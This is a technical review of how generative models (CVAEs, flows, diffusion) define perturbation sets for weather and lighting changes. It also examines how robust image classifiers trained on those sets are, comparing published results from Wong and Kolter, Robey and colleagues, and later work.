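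To be reversible, a flow needs a latent vector with as many entries as the image has colour values. That is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, compared with about 512 in Wong and Kolter's model. In the simplest example, each latent entry uᵢ scales one colour value, turning xᵢ into (1 + 0.1uᵢ)xᵢ. For a grey image at 0.5, a uniformly brighter copy at 0.6 has uᵢ = 2 everywhere, so its latent vector has length 2√3,072, or about 111. Painting a white 6 × 6 block on the grey image needs uᵢ = 10 on only 108 values, for a length of about 104. Any latent ball centred on zero that includes the brighter copy therefore includes the painted block. This flow encodes images perfectly but is no better than a ball of pixel noise.

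The quality of a flow's perturbation set would depend on how well the trained flow assigned short vectors to common changes and long vectors to strange ones, because at a large enough radius the set contains every image the flow can represent, including a truck in place of the frog. Exact encoding settles whether an image is inside the ball, but choosing the radius remains as hard as before.

### Diffusion models

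A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it gradually, often over tens of steps, each a full pass through a large network. Some versions add no fresh randomness, so their steps can run approximately backwards, from a photograph to the noise that would produce it. This procedure is called DDIM inversion. The search can start from that noise, so the region has a centre that corresponds to the clean image.

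According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), the basic attack on image classifiers inverts a clean image into a latent, then backpropagates the classifier's loss through the whole denoising process to adjust that latent. DiffAttack, by Chen and colleagues, introduced this method. It also adds two terms based on the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the image relate to one another and to the text prompt. One term pushes the image-to-text attention away from its original pattern to fool the classifier, and the other preserves the attention within the image to protect its structure. Related attacks alter faces, for example by transferring make-up.

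The closest application to weather and lighting is an attack on software that maps lanes and road edges from a car's cameras. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) introduces MIRAGE, which inverts real driving images into latents and searches nearby latents for the ones that most damage the map. The idea is that a model trained on real driving footage has learned how roads vary, so a nearby latent shows the same road with different shadows, moisture or surface texture.

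MIRAGE uses more than a distance limit to keep the road the same. It conditions the generator on a bird's-eye-view map of the road, through an add-on network called ControlNet, so that lanes stay where they are. It also adds a loss based on CLIP, a network that compares images with text, to steer the search towards plausible changes such as shadows. These additions help to find realistic failures, but they make the perturbation set harder to define. A latent vector is either inside a ball of radius ε or outside it, but a penalty for implausible images is weighed against the damage to the map, so an attacker can accept a little implausibility in return for a large error.

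The long chain of denoising steps also makes gradients unreliable and computationally demanding. *You Only Look One Step* (2025) proposes a shortcut that avoids sending them through the whole chain. One test started from generated images of ImageNet classes and searched for bounded changes to their latents that would fool a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Of the 1,179 images that the classifier originally labelled correctly, most fooled it after being optimised with the shortcut. Methods that sent the gradient through every step fooled it less often, changed the pictures more and reduced their quality. The test did not involve weather or lighting, but it suggests that gradients that take less computation need not be worse.

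The compute required remains a serious obstacle to adversarial training. With 50 denoising steps, the half-million generator calls in one pass through CIFAR-10 become 25 million. If the decoder accounted for most of the 28 hours that Wong and Kolter's adversarial training took, running it 50 times per call would take nearly two months, and the networks in modern diffusion models are much larger. Attacking a thousand images is much more practical than training.

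### No comparison on the same pairs

| Generator | Training data | Region for the search | Cost of one search step | Check on a real changed image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | Pairs | Ball with a radius from held-out pairs | One decoder pass | Encoder, then a search |
| Unpaired translation | Two collections | Box or normal distribution chosen beforehand | One generator pass | Search, if a matching clean image exists |
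| StyleGAN mixing | One collection | Small neighbourhoods of random styles | One generator pass | Optimisation for each image |
| Conditional flow | Pairs | Ball in a space as large as the image | One network pass | Exact |
| Diffusion with inversion | One large collection | Neighbourhood of the clean image's latent | Tens of passes, fewer with a shortcut | Approximate inversion |

None of the works discussed here fits two of these model families to the same pairs and compares the resulting sets, so claims that one family makes a better perturbation set rest on its design or on how good its images look. The nearest evidence is that Farinha and Clark's pair-trained network beat its rivals at relighting. But those rivals had no further training on the same flash photographs, so the test compares training data as much as models.

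A fair comparison would not be difficult to set up. A CVAE and a conditional flow could train on image pairs from the 12 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, and an unpaired model could train on the same images as two separately shuffled collections. The experimenters would set each model's radius using the same validation images, searching for the images' latent codes if a model has no encoder to produce them. They would then measure the approximation error on test pairs and the time per search step, and ask people to judge the worst images from each perturbation set.

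On present evidence, the CVAE is a strong choice where paired images exist, mainly because it makes the size of the perturbation set easy to calibrate. Without pairs, unpaired translation is the easiest substitute that still lets a defender choose the kind of weather. The sets it produces are useful for training, but robust accuracy measured over them is hard to relate to performance in real snow.

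### Scoring a change without a generator

All these models are meant to produce acceptable changes. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces projected displacement, which scores an existing change by how far it moves the image towards pictures of something else.

Let v be a training image with a different label from x. The direction from x to v is unsafe, since going all the way turns the picture into v. The score of a changed image x̃ is

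the maximum over v of ⟨x̃ − x, v − x⟩ / (½‖v − x‖²),

or zero if that is negative. The angle brackets multiply the two lists of differences entry by entry and add up the results. A score of 1 means that the change carries x halfway to some image of another class. The factor ½ is a rule of thumb. Without it, a change that went 90% of the way to a picture of a truck would score only 0.9 and would count as safe.

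In a two-pixel example, x = (0.4, 0.4) and the only image of another class is v = (0.4, 0.8). Half the squared distance between them is 0.08. Raising the second pixel by 0.2 gives a score of 0.2 × 0.4/0.08 = 1. Raising the first pixel or lowering the second by 0.2 gives a score of 0, although all three changes have the same ℓ2 and ℓ∞ size. The score also depends on the starting image. From x = (0.4, 0.2), which is farther from v, raising the second pixel by 0.2 gives a score of 0.67.

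Muthukumar and colleagues keep 50 representative training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so each image has 49,950 unsafe directions. The images that score at most 1 form a convex set centred on x, and if an attacker's change takes the image outside this set, scaling the change down brings it back in. Checking whether a real image is inside takes one formula, with no encoder or search.

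They tested whether the score separates changes that keep the label from changes that don't. For safe changes, they applied 30 types of corruption at five severities to 5,000 validation images. For unsafe changes, they took the difference between two validation images with different labels. Under the ℓ∞ norm, many corruptions were as large as the unsafe changes, so any limit that excluded the unsafe changes also excluded many safe ones. With projected displacement, a limit of 1 excluded the unsafe changes on average while keeping most corruptions, including strong noise and blur. DreamSim, a neural network tuned on human judgements of similarity, did about as well but needs that extra training.

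Severe weather is the exception, because at the highest severity, weather and digital corruptions such as loss of contrast scored as high threats under both projected displacement and DreamSim. Muthukumar and colleagues explain that these corruptions remove most of the information in the picture. The formula may also raise the scores. If some training image of another class is close to plain grey, any corruption that fades x more than halfway to grey will score above 1, even if a person can still make out the object. Wong and Kolter fitted their corruption set at this severity, so a limit of 1 would probably exclude much of the fog, frost and snow that their set is meant to cover.

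The set also contains most kinds of meaningless pixel noise, which no camera would record, because the score restricts movement only towards images of other classes. For this reason Muthukumar and colleagues tested classifiers on the overlap between their set and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 16/255. The best classifier had a robust accuracy of 32% on the overlap and 25% on the ball alone, while the weakest had 17% and 4%. They reused standard attacks and projected the results into the set, and they note that attacks designed for the new set would probably give lower figures.

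Projected displacement is therefore a poor replacement for a learned set of weather changes, but it could help find bad images in one. Scoring each worst-case image could automatically flag problems such as the object-hiding shadows that Wong and Kolter found by eye in their lighting set. A variant that counts only the object's pixels would work better here, since a dark background need not matter. In one example, a corruption of the background alone scored 1.4 under the standard formula and 0 under the variant, while a corruption of the object went from 0.68 to 1.78. The limit would first need testing against human judgements, because the standard one discards severe but readable weather along with images that nobody could label.

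## How robust is a classifier trained on the worst cases in the set?

After fitting a CVAE, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on the worst corruption or lighting that a search could find in its perturbation set. These classifiers had higher robust accuracy than any others they tested. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the same CVAE generated both the training images and the attacks, and Wong and Kolter describe only one kind of attack.

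### One training step

The generator stays fixed throughout, and only the classifier learns. For each training image x with label y, the program works as follows:

1. Set u = 0, the centre of the latent ball.
2. Generate the image g(u, x), run the classifier h on it, and compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to u.
3. Replace u with u + αG/‖G‖, a step of fixed length α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
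4. If u is now longer than ε, multiply it by ε/‖u‖, which shortens it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until u has taken T steps.
6. Generate an image from the final u, and adjust the classifier's parameters to reduce the loss on that image.

The gradient in step 2 passes through both networks. The program first computes how the loss depends on each colour value of the generated image, then how each colour value depends on u. Darkening a single pixel might raise the loss a lot, but the search cannot do it if no setting of u darkens that pixel alone.

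Suppose u has two entries, ε is 28 and α is 5.6. If the first gradient is (0.03, 0.04), its length is 0.05 and the step takes u from (0, 0) to (3.36, 4.48). A gradient of (3, 4) would give the same step. Scaling the gradient this way helps when the classifier is confident, because its loss is then nearly flat and an unscaled step would hardly move u. If the direction never changes, u reaches the edge of the ball at (16.8, 22.4) after five steps, and the projection cancels any further movement.

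Wong and Kolter used these values of ε and α for CIFAR-10, with seven steps per image. Their classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. They trained it for 100 passes through the data, which took 28 hours. For testing, they used a finer search of 50 steps, each a twentieth of the test radius, or 0.51 at radius 10.2.

They tuned the learning rate for the baseline, a classifier trained on the recorded corruptions, and used the same rate for all the other classifiers, which if anything favours the baseline. They watched for robust overfitting, where robust accuracy on new images falls late in training, but saw little of it. For every method, the classifier they selected was the one from the end of training.

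### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

The three test radii are the quartiles of the real corruptions' distances from the centre of the latent ball.

| Training images | ε = 2.7 | ε = 3.9 | ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Recorded corruptions | 42.4% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random draws from the CVAE | 68.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst cases from the CVAE | 72.1% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

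In their text, Wong and Kolter compare 66% for adversarial training at radius 3.9 with 17.8% for training on recorded corruptions, but the 17.8% is for radius 10.2. At radius 3.9, the figures are 66.1% and 37.2%, a gap of 29 points rather than 48. At radius 10.2, the gap is 38 points.

Most of that gain comes from using the generator at all. Training on its random draws instead of recorded corruptions adds about 26 points at every radius. Switching from random draws to worst cases adds only 3.5 and 2.8 more points at the two smaller radii, but 12.2 at the largest.

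The search probably matters more at radius 10.2 because of the shape of the latent distribution. In any one direction, a random draw lands more than 2.7 standard deviations from the centre about once in 300 draws, and more than 3.9 about once in 20,000. A classifier trained on millions of draws will therefore have trained on some images like those the attacker finds at these radii. An attacker can also go 10.2 standard deviations in a single direction, but a random draw will almost never do so, so only the adversarially trained classifier has trained on images that far out.

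The 10.1% for standard training is odd, because an attacker who can always find a wrong answer drives accuracy to zero. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 10%, so perhaps the generated corruptions at this radius are strong enough to make the undefended classifier label nearly everything as, for example, a frog. The search would then fail on images of frogs because no corruption changes the classifier's answer. Alternatively, the search may miss corruptions that would fool the classifier on a tenth of the images.

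The best classifier is 94.6% accurate on clean images, but its accuracy drops by more than 22 points under the search even at radius 2.7, where most of the changes are mild. Some of this loss may come before the search begins, because the centre of the ball decodes to a generated image rather than the clean photograph. Wong and Kolter don't report accuracy at radius 0, which would separate this effect from that of the search.

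### Classifiers built for other threats

Wong and Kolter also tested three classifiers trained with other methods. Two were the top-ranked models for ℓ2 and ℓ∞ pixel noise on the leaderboard of AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. Wong and Kolter trained the third with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each training image. All three did worse than the classifiers trained with the CVAE.

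Wong and Kolter give several caveats about this result. Robustness to one threat model need not carry over to another, and training against a particular threat model should give the best score on it. The other methods had no access to corrupted images, and the two pixel-noise models were trained for a different problem. The AugMix classifier scored below its published results, as it had for other users of the official code. Wong and Kolter included the comparison to satisfy readers' curiosity, and it is weak evidence about which method is better in general.

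Adversarial training on pixel noise also transferred poorly in an experiment with a different kind of generator. *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization* (2021) attacked classifiers by searching the latent space of a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. Standard classifiers and classifiers adversarially trained on pixel noise both lost much of their accuracy, and the adversarially trained ones were more prone to large drops.

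### Materials under the worst light

For lighting, robust accuracy is the share of pixels whose material the classifier still labels correctly under the lighting the search finds. The radii are the 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles.

| Training photographs | ε = 7.35 | ε = 8.81 | ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded lighting | 38.0% | 36.5% | 27.1% |
| Worst cases from the CVAE | 39.4% | 38.8% | 35.4% |

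These accuracies are low because the task is hard even without an attacker. A classifier trained under one fixed, neutral light labelled 37.2% of test pixels correctly, and 14.9% under attack at radius 17. Between radius 7.35 and radius 17, accuracy falls by only 4 points with adversarial training, compared with 11 points with training on recorded lighting. Training on random draws from the CVAE helped less than it had on CIFAR-10, because training on the recorded photographs already worked reasonably well.

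The 8-point advantage at radius 17 is hard to interpret because the worst cases begin to hide objects in shadow at that radius. At radius 7.35, where the images are more believable, the advantage is 1.4 points. A few rooms could account for a difference that small, because the test set has only 30 scenes and predictions for pixels in the same room tend to be right or wrong together.

The search also finds only one lighting condition for the whole photograph. If a lamp on the left makes the classifier mislabel the sofa and a lamp on the right makes it mislabel the floor, the score includes only one of these errors. The share of pixels that keep the correct label under every light in the set can't be higher than this score, and finding it would take a separate search for each pixel.

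### Results stop at radius 10.2

For lighting, Wong and Kolter report robust accuracy over the full perturbation set. For CIFAR-10-C, they trained at radius 28 but report no results beyond radius 10.2, which leaves out a quarter of the recorded corruptions, including much of the snow, frost and fog. The evidence for robustness is therefore weakest for weather.

Between radii 3.9 and 10.2, the adversarially trained classifier loses about 1.7 percentage points of accuracy per unit of radius. If the decline continued at that rate, accuracy at radius 28 would be about 26%. This is a rough guess, since the decline was steeper at smaller radii and could flatten further.

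The mismatch between the training and test radii could also have lowered the scores at the smaller radii. The training search could reach a radius of 28, so many of the images it found were probably far outside the tested region. A classifier trained at radius 10.2 might well score more than 55.6% at that radius. Wong and Kolter don't report training at any radius other than 28.

### How hard did the attacker try?

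A weak search inflates robust accuracy, and Wong and Kolter describe only one test attack, the 50-step search. They don't mention restarts, where the attacker repeats the search from several random starting points and an image counts as robust only if every attempt fails.

Suppose a classifier is truly robust on 50% of images and a single search succeeds on 90% of the rest. The measured robust accuracy is then 55%. A second search with an independent 90% chance of success on each remaining non-robust image would lower it to 50.5%. In practice, attempts on the same image are not independent, so the second search usually lowers it by less.

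Restarts need random starting points, because the training algorithm always starts at the centre and would retrace the same path if repeated on the same image and classifier. The code for Locus Lab's blog post also starts at the centre. A comment in the code says this is for simplicity and that a random start would also work. The code also returns the last image of the search, even if an earlier one had a higher loss. If the evaluation did this too, it would have left out of its count some failures that the search had found.

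If the search misses some of the worst cases, an adversarially trained classifier is particularly likely to benefit, since it learned to resist a very similar search. The test uses 50 smaller steps, which makes it only somewhat different from the coarser search used in training. Attack collections for pixel noise usually include a second loss function and a method that needs no gradients, in case a classifier's gradients are misleading. Wong and Kolter took two of their baselines from the AutoAttack leaderboard but don't describe running anything similar in latent space.

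The encoder could also supply good starting points. It maps the 12 recorded corruptions of each test image to latent vectors, and the attacker could start a search from each vector that lies inside the ball. Each search would then begin close to a real corruption, such as fog or blur.

Defences that use generative models have sometimes seemed more robust than they were. Robey describes DefenseGAN, which used a generative network to remove adversarial noise from images before classification. Other researchers later broke it by searching the network's outputs for the worst cases. In the 2021 normalizing-flow experiments, classifiers trained on latent perturbations withstood random ones but were still not fully robust when an attacker searched the latent space for the worst cases.

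### The same generator trains and attacks

A more basic problem, which a better search would not fix, is that the same decoder generates the perturbations for both training and testing. If it always draws fog a little too smoothly, the classifier is adversarially trained and tested only on smooth fog. The measured robust accuracy then doesn't show how the classifier would perform on grainier fog, however many restarts the attacker uses.

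The shared generator could also exaggerate the gap between the methods. A classifier trained on recorded corruptions was not trained on the decoder's output, so some of its errors may come from the decoder's quirks rather than difficult weather. The 26-point gain from training on random draws instead of recorded corruptions is nearly the same at all three radii, which is consistent with a constant penalty for unfamiliar images. But random draws also contain far more variety than 12 fixed copies of each photograph, which could produce the same gain. Testing the classifier trained on recorded corruptions on random draws, with no attacker, would help separate the two explanations.

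The adversarially trained classifier also labels 90.3% of the recorded corruptions correctly, but no attacker chose those corruptions. A simple worst-case test that avoids the generator would count a photograph as robust only if the classifier gets all 12 recorded copies right. Given the 90.3% average, the score on that test could be anywhere from zero, if the errors were spread across as many photographs as possible, to 90.3%, if they all fell on the same photographs.

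Attacking through a second generator would be a stronger test, and Wong and Kolter could have done it without any new training. The CVAE they had fitted to any-to-any pairs can also start from a clean photograph, and its decoder has different quirks, although the architecture and the corruptions are the same. None of the later work described here attacks the 2020 classifiers again, either through a second generator or with a stronger search.

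The closest outside check, *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022), uses new classifiers. It follows Wong and Kolter's recipe to fit a CVAE to sheared (slanted) MNIST digits, then uses a program that tries to prove that no member of the set changes the classifier's answer. Unlike a search, a proof can't miss an adversarial image, so the share of images with a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

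| Training | Accuracy on generated images | Proved robust at radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 78.7% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial, on pixel noise | 79.5% | 73.8% |
| Random draws from a generator | 96.5% | 86.6% |

The last column covers the first 500 test images that each classifier labelled correctly. Training on generated images again came out well ahead, and this result doesn't rely on a gradient search. The second and third rows show that average accuracy can be a misleading measure of robustness. Invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features that predict the label equally well across different training conditions, had about the same average accuracy on generated images as pixel-noise training, but half as many proofs. Some proofs may be missing only because the program can fail to find a proof that exists.

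The check is narrow. A radius of 0.1 is a tenth of one standard deviation, the networks were small, and the images used in the proofs also came from a learned generator. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is only as good as the generator. They recommend that people examine each counterexample to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. Doing that for the 2020 classifiers would show how many of their failures at radius 10.2 involve believable corruptions.

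### Training through one generator, testing outside it

Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, trained a classifier through a generator, letting the attacker change the parameters of an image-to-image network instead of a latent vector. Combined with AugMix and a related method, this improved on the best published results for CIFAR-10-C at the time. It also improved robustness to worst-case pixel noise. Neither test used the network that produced the training images, so the benefit was not limited to images from that network. But the CIFAR-10-C test measures average accuracy, and the worst-case test covers only pixel noise, so this work also leaves robustness to the worst fog untested.

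Also in 2021, Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, changed what the inner search looks for. They assume that the defender knows which attributes may vary, such as an object's size or an image's rotation, but has no examples of the changed images. Their search moves the attributes and the classifier's internal features as far as possible from the original, while a second term in the objective keeps the classifier's answer correct. A latent search for the highest loss may well return a black rectangle, and this search is less likely to. But it also steers away from the images the classifier gets wrong, which are the ones a worst-case defence most needs to train on.

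## Does it help with ordinary weather and lighting, and is the worst-case search needed?

In ordinary use, nobody chooses the weather or lighting to fool a classifier, so its average accuracy on changed images matters as well as its worst-case accuracy. In 2020, training on the CVAE's output raised average accuracy for image corruptions and lowered it for lighting. In both experiments, training on worst cases gave almost the same average accuracy as training on random draws.

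### Accuracy on image corruptions

Wong and Kolter tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers on clean photographs, on the 12 types of corruption they had used to train the CVAE, and on three types they had left out: Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

| Training images | Clean | 12 fitted types | 3 unseen types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% |
| Recorded corruptions | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
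| Random draws from the CVAE | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| Worst cases from the CVAE | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% |
| AugMix | 92.0% | 68.8% | 82.9% |
| Pixel noise, ℓ2 | 90.8% | 74.4% | 82.8% |
| Pixel noise, ℓ∞ | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% |
| Smoothed, latent noise 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 84.2% |
| Smoothed, latent noise 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.9% |
| Smoothed, latent noise 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 65.0% |

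Training on random draws gives better results than training on recorded corruptions in every column. The error rate falls from 12.3% to 9.5% on the fitted corruption types and from 15.0% to 10.4% on the unseen ones. Compared with standard training, training on recorded corruptions lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points, while training on random draws lowers it by only 0.7.

A likely reason is variety, since the generator makes a new image at each pass while the recorded copies never change. The recorded copies are also all at the highest severity, but the learned set probably includes milder versions.

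The result on unseen types is less impressive than it looks, because Gaussian blur resembles defocus blur, one of the fitted types, and Wong and Kolter report only the average over the three unseen types. Classifiers trained with AugMix or pixel noise, without any corrupted photographs, also did much better on these three types than on the other 12. Random draws from the learned set still add nearly 7 points to AugMix's score, so the set contributes something that generic alterations don't.

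Replacing random draws with worst cases changes the three accuracies by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 points. The first change is ten photographs out of 10,000. Wong and Kolter give one figure per method, without a spread over repeated runs, so differences this small don't show which is better. The search takes much more computation, because each training image needs eight forward and backward passes through the classifier instead of one, as well as seven through the generator.

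The last three rows are for smoothed classifiers, which train on images generated from random latent noise of the stated standard deviation. They classify a test image by majority vote over many perturbed copies of it. At the two lower noise levels they have the best accuracy on the fitted types, but on unseen types they are more than 5 points less accurate than classifiers trained ordinarily on random draws. At a noise level of 3.19, the smoothed classifier is less accurate on unseen types than one that never trained on corruptions.

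### Why real lighting gave the opposite result

In a 2020 experiment, the classifier trained on recorded lighting labelled 45.2% of pixels correctly in recorded photographs of the 30 test scenes. Training on worst-case lighting from the CVAE gave 41.7%, and training on random draws from it gave 41.5%. Both were better than training under a single fixed light (37.2%). A smoothed classifier reached only 30.7%.

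The generator could add less variety here because each of the roughly 960 training scenes already had 25 real photographs, and the test scenes used the same kind of bounced flash. A flash at a given angle also lights a room the same way every time, whereas programmed snow varies. New samples from the generator therefore mostly repeat lighting that the photographs already cover.

The generator may also have removed detail that the task needs. Its reconstruction error was 0.0040, a typical miss of 6% of the brightness range and about seven times the error of the corruption model. A frog is still recognizable in a slightly smoothed image, but telling wood from plastic can depend on faint grain or a small highlight. Robey and colleagues (2020) showed that a generator's quality affects the classifier trained with it. They saved a different generator, an image-translation network, at eight points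 between 10 and 4,000 training iterations, then used each version to train a classifier of house numbers. Accuracy on high-contrast images rose as the network improved. After 10 iterations the network produced only noise, and the classifier trained with it did no better than one trained without it.

Training a classifier on encoder-decoder reconstructions of every recorded photograph could show whether lost detail or the random draws explain the lighting result. The reconstructions keep the 25 real lighting conditions but have the decoder's level of detail. Accuracy near 41% would point to lost detail, and accuracy near 45% to the random draws. If lost detail is the cause, a relighting network like those from 2026, which carry fine detail over from the original photograph, might fix the problem.

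### Three ways to choose the snow

Robey and colleagues also introduced three ways of choosing a nuisance code: a random draw, the worst of k random draws, and a gradient search. These are the methods that later researchers have compared most directly.

Suppose the code is a single number from 0 to 1 that sets snow density, and the loss rises steadily with density. A random draw averages 0.5, the highest of ten draws averages 0.91, and a gradient search reaches 1, so ten draws nearly match the search. With eight such numbers, only one draw in 256 has all of them in the more harmful half, and the search has a larger advantage if the gradients are reliable.

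Robey and colleagues compared the strategies in 2020 on seven changes. For each change, the classifiers trained on labelled images without it, and the generator learned it from unlabelled images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Random draws | Worst of k | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, high brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
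| SVHN, high contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, high brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, high contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Gradient search does better than random sampling by 16.5 points in one row and worse by 18.9 in another. The strategies differ much less on the weather rows. Robey and colleagues suggest random sampling when the data contain many different conditions and gradient search when they contain a single difficult one.

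Results for the worst of k random draws are never more than 2.5 points from those for plain random draws, and the way the algorithm picks the worst draw may explain this. In each of the k rounds, the program draws a new code for every image in a batch and adds up the losses. It keeps the round with the highest total rather than the worst code for each image, so a harmful draw for one image is averaged with mild draws for the others. For 64 independent images with the same spread of losses, this raises the average loss by only an eighth (1/√64) as much as choosing separately for each image would.

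Gradient search is also sensitive to its settings. On SVHN brightness, Robey and colleagues got 81.9% with one step and 75.6% with five. Both figures are far above the table's 52.2% for a change with the same name, so the set-ups must have differed. *Towards Robustness to Natural Variations and Distribution Shift* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and Caceres, 2024) used a generator from Robey and colleagues on the same kind of problem, with five training runs per method. At high brightness, gradient search reached 80.3%, the worst of several draws 79.8% and random draws 78.4%. AugMix did better than all three, with 82.6%, but this version of AugMix was trained with the same brightness formula that produced the test images, and a learned generator has little to offer where a formula describes the change.

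### Snow and rain on traffic signs in 2026

Two years later, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory turned to changes that are harder to specify. They used *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of cropped traffic signs of 14 types under 12 challenging conditions, each at five severities. They resized the signs to 32 × 32 pixels and trained on 19,610 signs without weather, pairing each with an altered copy and adding the two losses. They tested on 3,334 images for each severity of snow and of rain. They ran every method five times with different random seeds, using ten draws for worst-of-k and ten steps for gradient search.

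The next table covers the heaviest weather, severity 5, with the generator also set to severity 5.

| Training | Snow accuracy | Rain accuracy | Rain calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs only | Below 70% | 57.9% | Above 30% |
| Worst-case pixel noise | Below 70% | 54.0% | Above 30% |
| AugMix | About 55% | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| One random draw | 76.1% | 59.2% | 20 to 22% |
| Worst of ten draws | 76.2% | 59.5% | 20 to 22% |
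| Gradient search | 75.8% | 62.8% | 20.6% |

The calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy, taken over groups of predictions with similar confidence. A classifier that is 96% confident on average but right 76% of the time has an error of at least 20%. Training with the generator cut this error by about a third compared with training on clean signs. That could matter for a vehicle that slows down or ignores its camera when confidence is low.

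In snow, all three strategies gained several points over the baselines and were within half a point of each other. In rain, random draws gained only 1.3 points over training on clean signs alone, and gradient search added another 3.6 points. Starting the gradient search from the worst of ten draws took 20 generator calls per image and reached 60.1%, lower than gradient search alone.

The choice of training severity had a larger effect. Setting the generator to severity 2 instead of 5 raised accuracy on severity 5 rain by about 7 points, to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with gradient search. Setting it to heavy rain may produce many unreadable signs, which teach the classifier little. On the heaviest snow, however, severity 5 training was 2 to 3 points better for some methods. Robey and colleagues had also found in 2020 that mild examples can prepare a classifier for heavier weather. With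 a generator fitted to severity 2 rain, they reached 74.8% at severity 5, against 66.9% for ordinary training that included labelled severity 2 images.

### How firm is the difference?

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues compared the best random-draw classifier with the best gradient-search classifier using Welch's t-test, which measures how surprising a gap would be if the two methods were equally good on average. For snow at severity 5, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.3-point advantage for the search to a 1.9-point advantage for random draws, so any real benefit from the search is probably small. For rain, the interval for the search's advantage runs from 1.0 to 7.2 points, with a p-value of 0.016. The calibration differences were not significant for snow or rain.

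The researchers conclude that random draws match gradient search, with no statistically significant drop at severity 5, but their rain result contradicts this. The rain result is itself uncertain, because its p-value of 0.016 is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above 0.0125, the threshold after a standard correction for the four tests they ran. They also seem to have picked the best classifiers by their scores on the test images, which favours settings that happened to suit those images.

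The five seeds show how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they depend on the choice of test signs. Temel and colleagues took their real signs from 49 video sequences and put about 30% of them in the test set. If the 2026 test kept that split, its 3,334 signs come from about 15 sequences, and neighbouring frames show nearly the same sign. Testing on signs from other streets could change all the scores, and possibly the gap between methods.

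AugMix's weak results may also be poor evidence about the method itself. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues replaced its usual consistency loss, which rewards giving similar answers to differently altered copies of an image, with the summed loss they used for the other methods. In Robey and colleagues' 2020 experiments, AugMix scored between 0.56% and 1.10% on three corruptions of photographs from 50 ImageNet classes. Random guessing would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in the test. Wong and Kolter's AugMix classifier also fell short of AugMix's published results. None of these comparisons is good evidence that a learned generator beats a well-tuned set of hand-written alterations.

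### Where the snow came from

Temel and colleagues simulated the weather in CURE-TSR with Adobe After Effects, a video-effects program. *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) describes how they did this for the videos the signs come from. Snow combines a glow effect, a white tint and a model of falling flakes, and rain combines a gradient effect, a bluish tint and a model of drops. They set the severity levels by eye. Even at severity 1, raindrops appear all over the scene and hide parts of signs, which may be why rain is harder than snow for most classifiers.

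So a generator fitted to these images learns to imitate After Effects. The effects used don't include wet roads, snow stuck to a sign or spray on a lens. This test therefore can't support one reason Martínez-Martínez and colleagues give for using learned generators, which is that they can reproduce realistic features of snow and rain. Some of the signs were also as small as 3 × 7 pixels before resizing, and no training method can recover a sign that small behind heavy snow.

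Testing on a separate simulator would help a little. *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness* criticises earlier evaluations for testing either on random changes, which don't measure worst-case performance, or on samples from the same generative model used in training, which favours the trained method. It proposes testing on physics simulators of rain and snow instead. The CURE-TSR comparison only partly avoids the second problem, because its test images don't come from the generator but probably come from the same effects program as the generator's training images. It also measures only average accuracy, not accuracy under the worst snowfall.

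### When the search repays its cost

The gradient search takes more computation only during training, when each image needs ten generator calls instead of one. Once trained, all the classifiers take the same time to label an image.

Random draws are a sensible default for ordinary weather and lighting. They came within half a point of the worst-case search in average accuracy on CIFAR-10 corruptions, indoor lighting and severe snow. The compute saved is better used to choose the training severity. In heavy rain, changing the severity gained about 7 points, roughly twice what gradient search gained over random draws. Training with random draws at both severities takes two generator calls per image, a fifth as many as one run of gradient search. A fair choice between the two severities requires some heavy-rain images that are not used in the final test.

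The worst-case search is worthwhile when harmful conditions are rare among random draws, as green and blue digits were in the coloured-digit experiment of Gowal and colleagues. Heavy rain on signs may be a weaker example. Before running a search, a defender can draw a few thousand images from the generator and count how often the classifier fails. If failures are frequent, training on random draws will include plenty of them. If they are rare but a short gradient search finds them easily, and people can still read the images, the classifier can learn from the images the search finds.

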